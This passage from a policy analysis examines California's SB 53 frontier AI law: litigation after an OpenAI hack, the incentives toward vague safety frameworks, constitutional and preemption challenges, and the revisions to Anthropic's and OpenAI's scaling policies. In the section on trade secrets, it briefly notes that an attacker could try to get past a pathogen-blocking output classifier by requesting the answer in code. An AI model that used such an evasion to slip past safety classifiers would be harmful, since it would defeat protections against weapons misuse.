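In November, however, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he relied on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. So the objection holds for SB 53 but not for California law as a whole.

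Still, a lawsuit is a slow way to handle an emergency. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Bonta sued almost four months later. Courts can issue urgent orders much faster, but only after the state learns of the danger and convinces a judge. Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This suggests he thinks the state doesn't already have that power.

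### A strict framework and a nearly empty one

Imagine two large developers, Alder and Birch, with equally capable models. Alder's framework contains these commitments:

- Alder will test each model for help with pathogens every three months during training.
- If a model scores above 60 percent on that test, Alder will stop training it until the company's security meets a named standard.
- Alder will release a model only after three outside specialists have each spent 100 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed.

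Birch's framework covers all ten required topics in four pages. Its central passage reads: "We assess our models for catastrophic risk at times we consider appropriate and apply the mitigations we judge proportionate. We may consult outside experts."

Assume that a court would accept Birch's document as a framework. The same conduct then has different legal consequences for the two companies.

| What the company does | Alder | Birch |
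|---|---|---|
| Continues training after a model scores 70 percent on the pathogen test, with no change in security | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Releases a model after the three specialists have spent 90 hours each | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Releases a model with no outside testing, and says so | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Never assesses its models for catastrophic risk | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Claims outside testing that never took place | Unlawful | Unlawful |
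| Releases a new model without a transparency report | Unlawful | Unlawful |

If Alder releases its model after 270 hours of outside testing and Birch releases its model after none, only Alder has broken the law. Alder is liable even if it shows that it miscounted the hours in good faith, though a court could set a low penalty.

Each precise commitment a developer makes is another one it could violate. Suppose Alder makes 20 such commitments and has a 5 percent chance of missing each one in a given year. If the misses are independent, Alder has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one violation that year. Under the same assumptions, Birch, which has two commitments it could conceivably break, has about a 10 percent chance.

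### Why it pays to write vaguely

A company gains something from a specific promise, such as the trust of customers or an advantage in recruiting. Call that benefit *B*, and let *q* be the chance that the company will break the promise, whether by mistake or under commercial pressure. As before, *p* is the chance that somebody discovers a breach and acts on it, and *C* is what the company then loses. A company that looks only to its own interest makes the promise when

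*B* > *q* × *p* × *C*.

Suppose including a promise in its framework is worth $3 million to a company, which has a 5 percent chance of breaking the promise and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught costs $80 million, the expected loss is $2 million and the company makes the promise. If it costs $200 million, the expected loss is $5 million and the company leaves the promise out.

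This complicates the supporters' theory that a high *p* × *C* makes companies keep their promises, because a high *p* × *C* also discourages companies from making them. Larger fines and better detection would therefore make the promises in frameworks more reliable, but without a minimum standard they could also lead companies to promise less. For now the fines are small and breaches are hard to detect, so SB 53 itself may create only a mild incentive. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably matter more.

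A company risks almost nothing by promising what it was certain to do anyway. It has the most reason to leave out commitments it might later want to break, such as a promise to stop training, and those are the ones that would constrain it.

Anthropic's decision to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework is consistent with this incentive, though the company may have had other reasons.

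The ban on false statements might also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by the forum user tlevin, argued that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk if a wrong statement can bring a penalty. Tlevin replied that they can't avoid the subject, because they must publish frameworks and risk assessments. The commenter answered that this requirement doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, where saying nothing remains safest. Tlevin still thought the ban beneficial overall, provided companies have to say "sufficiently detailed things" about catastrophic risk.

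Birch shows why that condition matters, because its statement that it applies "the mitigations we judge proportionate" would be very hard to prove false. The ban on false statements stops a company from claiming safeguards it lacks, which makes Alder's detailed claims more believable, but it doesn't require Birch to have more safeguards or to describe them more precisely.

The remaining pressure is embarrassment. Winshell counted only five companies that met the law's thresholds in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few frameworks to compare, researchers and journalists would quickly notice one like Birch's, and a company that sells to cautious businesses or recruits safety-minded engineers might lose customers or recruits. This puts real pressure on a single laggard, but it depends on the other companies continuing to publish something better, and Alder's lawyers have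 reason to recommend a framework more like Birch's.

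## The case that state disclosure laws already go too far

Industry critics can also argue from a weak document like Birch's that if four vague pages satisfy the law, California is making companies produce paperwork that protects nobody. These critics include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the free-market think tank R Street Institute, the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and the Trump administration. Much of what they have published is about state AI laws as a group, and some of those laws require far more than SB 53 does, so each objection needs to be checked against California's text.

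### Paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting rules

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that a duty to study catastrophic harms can pull safety staff away from fixing routine safety problems, which would help more users. If a company moved two of its ten safety engineers onto frameworks and risk summaries, it would have a fifth fewer people to fix, say, a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses. They also argue that state disclosure laws make developers assess risks without a comparable assessment of benefits, which could discourage a release that would do much more good than harm. That criticism fits SB 53, since none of the ten topics a framework must cover concerns benefits. But under SB 53, only a company's own framework can require it to hold back a model.

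The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* complains that the law punishes "paperwork" and formalities when it should punish harm. This describes SB 53 accurately, since the Act penalises only breaches of its own duties. The article argues that government should regulate AI "as little as possible", partly because officials can't keep up with the engineers they oversee. It concedes that most of California's new AI laws are manageable for the industry, but warns that such laws often stifle ideas gradually.

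The same article warns that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The author says ChatGPT largely wrote the opening summary that contains this warning, but endorses the summary. It gives no example, but suppose a company explains in its framework that a second program reads each finished answer and blocks any that describe how to grow a pathogen. A competitor would learn how the safeguard works without paying to develop it, and an attacker could try to get around it by asking for the answer in code.

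Supporters reply that the Act lets the company redact this kind of detail. This answers most of the objection, though every redaction makes it harder for outside readers to judge whether the company kept its promise.

The third complaint is that developers sell one model to the whole country while each state writes its own rules. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example of a real conflict came from online safety rather than AI, where some laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so.

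### What is known about the cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The most prominent industry figure covers state AI laws as a whole. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It doesn't estimate the effect of SB 53 separately, and SB 53 places no duties on a business that merely uses AI.

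Perault and Ramaswamy cite two other figures, which also come from different kinds of law. The first is from a study of Europe's privacy law, which applies to ordinary businesses of every size. The study found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law took effect, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies. The second is a legislative committee's estimate for AB 1018, a California bill on discriminatory AI decisions that would have required performance evaluations and outside audits. The committee estimated that the bill could cost local government agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

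SB 53's main duties fall on very few companies. Winshell counted five for 2025. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors a federal bill on the same subject, as referring to a "handful" of companies at the frontier. The start-ups Andreessen Horowitz is most concerned for often have no general counsel or head of policy. Such a company is unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations, and if it did, the revenue test would exempt it from the framework requirement.

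The argument about size still applies to some extent among the covered companies, because much of the cost of compliance is probably fixed. Suppose a framework, its annual review and the quarterly risk summaries cost $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. A developer near the threshold would therefore have more reason to resent the law than its largest rivals would. Perault and Ramaswamy suspect that large companies may even welcome such rules for this reason. OpenAI's later request for a stronger SB 53 is consistent with that suspicion, though a company could also ask for stronger rules because it thinks they are needed.

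According to AEI, the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislators also based their law on California's text. A company can therefore probably write one framework and adapt it, which costs much less than writing three.

The laws differ more in their details. Under the agreement on New York's act that Governor Hochul announced in December 2025, developers were to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A company can obey both by meeting the shorter deadline. This is an inconvenience rather than a conflict like the one in Schruers's age-verification example, where obeying one law makes it harder to obey another. The stronger worry is that the laws may diverge further, since three legislatures can now amend theirs separately and other states may pass their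 own.

### Investment and releases in 2026

AI investment in California boomed during SB 53's first year, which one might not expect if the law were driving AI companies away. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper says California received 90 percent of all venture capital in the United States, but also that it received three times as much as every other state combined, which would be only 75 percent. On either figure California led by a wide margin, and its large developers kept releasing frontier models.

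These figures rule out a collapse, but they can't show that the law did no harm, because nobody knows how much investors would have spent without it. If the law had cost California 1 percent of its AI investment, the loss would be almost $4 billion, yet too small to detect in a boom of this size. Investors may also have expected the law before 2026, since Newsom signed it in September 2025.

California's share of national investment is also a poor test of how burdensome SB 53 is, because the law defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, regardless of where its offices are. The law would very likely still apply to a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin but kept selling in California, so even a very burdensome version might not drive any companies out of the state.

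Economists often estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies just above a threshold with those just below it. There are too few companies to do that here, with about five large frontier developers, two of which receive half the investment. The harm that critics fear most, such as a company dropping a useful feature on a cautious lawyer's advice, also doesn't show up in investment totals. The evidence therefore shows that disclosure duties are compatible with a thriving industry, but not whether they do a little harm or none.

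### The Commerce Clause objection

By the start of December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53. The legal threat comes from arguments companies have raised against other state laws, including one based on the Constitution's Commerce Clause.

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer that it also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is known as the **dormant Commerce Clause**. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, it bars a state from discriminating against businesses from other states, burdening interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, or regulating conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.

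SB 53 treats a Texan developer and a Californian one alike, so a challenger would have to rely on the other two parts.

Courts call the comparison of burdens and benefits *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case. In the leading recent example, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. A producer could change all its farms, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. The four dissenting justices cited estimated costs of $290 million to $348 million and the law's likely effect on farmers who never sold in California.

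A challenge to SB 53 would start from a weaker position than that of the pork producers, who had a cost estimate and still lost. California would argue that the law's benefit is a lower risk of mass casualties among its own residents. A challenger would answer that no one has shown that the paperwork lowers that risk, and the industry could cite the sceptics' criticism of vague frameworks in support.

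Perault and Ramaswamy object that New York's act, as the legislature first passed it, would reach out-of-state conduct by making a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about safety practices chosen and carried out outside New York. California's SB 53 does the same to a company that trains its models in Texas. Unlike pork producers, who could keep a separate operation for California, an AI company can't keep a separate training run for the state. And a developer that gives away its model's weights can hardly keep them out of any state.

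The objection that SB 53 regulates conduct outside California looks weak. The pork law dictated how farmers in Iowa had to house their pigs, but SB 53 leaves a Texan developer free to decide how to train a model, as long as it describes its own practices and follows them. The Supreme Court also declined in the pork case to adopt a flat rule against state laws with effects elsewhere. Some lower courts still enforce a version of that rule, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of drugs in sales between companies outside the state. But a duty to publish a document interferes much less with an out-of-state transaction than control of its price does.

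Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against Colorado, whose AI Act tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems. xAI argued in its April 2026 complaint that the act applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the act before a court could rule.

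### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. A law that orders a company to publish a safety framework compels speech. Whether such a law is constitutional depends on which test a court applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this. Two stricter tests apply to other kinds of speech.

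| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without reaching much too far |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, including opinions on contested subjects | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

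The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has twice ruled against the state in cases about technology companies. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made large social media platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced the platforms to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached the same result for a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material.

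The second case is closer to SB 53 because it also involved a company's written assessment of a risk. But the risk there was that children would see lawful content, so the state was asking companies to judge speech, whereas SB 53 covers pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control. A challenger could still argue that a model's answers are speech too, and that whether AI might escape human control is controversial.

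xAI is now testing these principles in a case about another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between competing models, so they count as commercial speech even though they don't advertise anything, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had claimed that California wanted to influence the viewpoints its models express, but the judge found nothing in the statute's language to suggest this.

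xAI appealed, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the appeal matters for SB 53. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. The company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a test close to *Zauderer*. If the appeals court adopted xAI's position in a broad ruling, it could endanger the disclosure duties in all three states' frontier laws. xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which allows redactions. The vagueness argument might find a target in phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

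*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

Business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws, and the state won only part of the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts that investors can use. It held that the state probably can't make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. It also held that the state probably can't make them publish assessments of the financial risk that climate change poses to them, because such assessments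 involve predictions about an uncertain future and value-laden judgments on a contested subject.

The decision isn't about AI, but if a court applied the same distinction to SB 53, the law's duties would fare differently:

- **Basic facts in a transparency report**, such as a model's release date and languages, are close to what *Zauderer* allows.
- **Test results and the role of outside evaluators** describe things that have already happened to the company's own product. They resemble the emissions figures that the court accepted.
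- **The framework** is mixed. A sentence such as "we test every model for help with pathogens before release" states a fact about the company's operations. To set a capability threshold, though, the company must predict what a model might enable and judge how much danger is too much. A challenger would compare this with the climate-risk reports that the court rejected.

California could answer that a framework covers a company's own product and precautions, while the climate reports covered how future weather, laws and lawsuits might affect a business. It could add that customers such as hospitals and banks may want to know how a supplier controls its models, and that preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The state would still need to show that no less restrictive method would work. In the climate case, the court thought California could have encouraged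 voluntary disclosure instead, and AI companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53.

The court also said that the state could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly. Applied to AI, this reasoning would favour safety standards over disclosure, because regulating conduct raises fewer free-speech problems than regulating what companies publish. If a company defeated SB 53 on these grounds, California might return to something like SB 1047.

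These questions remain unsettled because the ruling concerned only whether to suspend the climate laws while the case continues. The panel split 2–1, and the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that the dissenting judge would have blocked even the emissions disclosures. He reasoned that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. If that view prevailed, SB 53's required summaries of test results would be at risk too.

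### The attempt at federal preemption

Congress could make these disputes irrelevant by overriding the state laws, known as **preemption**, but its attempts have failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By March 2026, Republicans had failed twice to attach preemption to unrelated legislation and were considering using a package of children's online safety bills for a third attempt, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

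President Trump had meanwhile acted alone. His executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. As Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains, the order doesn't itself invalidate any state law. It set three things in motion:

1. The Justice Department was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which it did on 9 January 2026.
2. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to withhold certain federal broadband money from the states that kept them. The money at stake was about $21 billion nationally.
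3. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

The order names only Colorado's act. SB 53 could still have fallen under the second item, because Commerce was to look especially for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. The third item has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't require a model to change its answers.

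In its one prominent court case, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. It argued that the state's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. SB 53 contains no comparable provision, so a federal suit against it would need a different legal argument.

In a February 2026 memo, the White House said the administration was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI transparency bill and called the bill "unfixable", according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The one-page memo gave no legal reasons. The bill, sponsored by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to reintroduce it. He told the December panel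 that states had stepped in because Congress hadn't acted.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection" the same day (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC argues more broadly that neither the president nor an agency can repeal a state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws, and EPIC objected that the commission lacks that authority.

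The first detailed bill was less friendly to developers than the White House's language suggested. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while leaving states free to regulate its use. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's revenue threshold and its figures for deaths and damage match California's.

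The draft federal bill would have been stricter for large developers than SB 53, which requires no audits and has no daily penalty. A company that supported it would show that it objects more to having many sets of rules than to the strictness of any one set. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

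Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, external audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) paraphrases Trahan's office as saying that the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

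The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the ban on new state obligations with **floor preemption**, under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

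A federal floor would give the industry only part of what it wants, because any state could still add to the national minimum. Someone would also have to decide which of two differently worded laws protects people more. California's SB 53 might often be the weaker one because, unlike the federal bill, it doesn't require independent audits.

Supporters of SB 53 point out that its drafters anticipated a federal law. Besides yielding to federal preemption, the Act lets OES accept an equivalent federal incident report, which would spare a company duplicate paperwork without waiting for a court to find a conflict. But this provision covers only incident reports, so unless Congress displaces the state rules on frameworks, a developer that had published a framework under federal law would still have to publish one under California law and follow both frameworks.

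## What the published frameworks commit companies to, and how they have been revised

A federal or state transparency law holds companies to documents they draft themselves, so its strength depends on how those documents are worded. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, and both companies have since rewritten them. The successive versions show what a developer is willing to promise and which promises it later withdraws.

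Both documents are voluntary. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, for SB 53, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The voluntary documents also set a higher threshold for catastrophe than the statute does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An engineered disease that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition, and probably not under Anthropic's. A company that copied its voluntary thresholds into its compliance framework could therefore leave out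 harms the law covers.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

OpenAI tracks whether its models can help make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each of these three abilities has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

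Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may have reached High in biology. The process then runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as testing by human experts.
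3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

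If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI must not release the model but may continue developing it under suitable security. At the Critical threshold, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this wording would let the company resume work once it had written the safeguards down. Another passage largely prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

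The group reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including test scores, and the passage that introduces the scores gives no figures. So a reader who saw a model's score could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI should have treated the model as High.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It relies less on fixed consequences and more on published explanations.

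| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known biological and chemical weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Evidence | Automated tests, then further study if the advisory group wants it | Tests and other evidence, which the company sets out in a Risk Report |
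| Who decides | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If safeguards fall short | No release at High, no further development at Critical | The company explains why the benefits justify the risk, and promises delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but its compliance framework has to address them because SB 53 lists them as a catastrophic risk.

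Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a test that outsiders could apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

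In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not meet this part of the threshold, even if AI tools were the only thing keeping it steady. Suppose the yearly gain would fall to threefold without these tools but stays at ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the pace, but the model still falls short. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may continue without accelerating. The definition matters because the company calls a model "highly capable" only once it crosses this threshold, and its promises to delay development apply only around such models.

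### Which promises an outsider could check

The commitments in the two documents differ greatly in how easily anyone outside the company could show that it had broken them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could find it broken | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Publish the scope of testing, and the evaluations in each tracked category, for major releases |
| Depends on the company's judgement | Delay development "as needed" if no competitor is close behind | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and use outside testers "when available and feasible" |
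| Statement of intent | Safety goals that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | "We expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical |

If Anthropic published a Risk Report on 1 March and nothing by 2 September, anyone could see that it was late. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days. Outsiders can check these promises about documents, but the company mostly decides for itself whether it has kept its promises about conduct, such as how strong a safeguard must be or when to stop.

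OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold is a partial exception. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold, but once it announces that one has, outsiders know that the promise applies. They can then ask which safeguards OpenAI has specified and whether development continued without them. A company that wanted to avoid those questions would have a reason to delay the announcement.

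Statements of intent do not bind companies, as OpenAI showed in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. The post linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier but apparently had not finished it. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework before a model reached Critical.

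Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons is firmer than most. The company says these protections, which include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), will remain at least as robust as its first set. An outside researcher could test that by attacking both versions, if Anthropic made the old one available. Without it, the researcher could find weaknesses in the current protections but could not show that they have become weaker.

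### How Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a much stronger promise about conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, summarized it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, so the company would have to wait if the measures weren't ready.

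Anthropic had loosened some details well before then. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four small lapses, according to the revision log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the old deadline led to rushed work. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous threshold, because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence.

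These lapses are known because Anthropic reported them, to its credit. They also show that a precise rule can be awkward for a company even without a legal penalty. If the three-month deadline had been part of an SB 53 framework, missing it by three days would have been a violation.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard too. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated attackers working inside the company for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded one.

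Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the central promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For example, it recommends that any developer with a model capable of automating research make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal and misuse it. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee how safe a model capable of automating research will be.

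Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer. If a cautious developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It adds that nobody can specify years ahead which tests and safeguards will be adequate, and that fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid".

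The second argument supports replacing a list of controls with a general standard, but not dropping the promise to stop when that standard isn't met. Only the collective action argument supports dropping the promise, and it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. A pause that rivals ignored would remove only one developer's contribution to the risk, but one that persuaded customers, legislators or other developers to demand the same could reduce the total. A company that announces in advance that it won't stop alone gives up some of that influence and gives its rivals the same reason to continue.

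A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, called Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other developers, it could have said so in the text. When another participant claimed that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, the commenter replied that it did. Anthropic's own account supports the commenter's view that the earlier policy was unconditional, since it describes that version as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did.

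The new version also added duties. Risk Reports must give Anthropic's view of the absolute risk from its models, even where it thinks a rival's models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees must be able to read each report in full, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. A report that covers a highly capable model must go to an outside reviewer if the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to take a serious risk secretly, but they don't prevent it from taking one.

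### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models:

- **It is alone in the lead.** If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

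The promises don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors reach the threshold together. Anthropic and one competitor have strong safeguards, but the other competitor has almost none. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. One reckless developer is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its commitment in the situation where total risk would probably be highest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which leaves the decision open.

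A delay can also end the first promise. Suppose Anthropic leads by six months, needs ten months to build adequate safeguards, and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing, it has to wait about four months, after which this promise no longer prevents it from proceeding with unfinished safeguards. Under the earlier pledge, it would have waited all ten months. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

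OpenAI's framework sets a fixed requirement but permits an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

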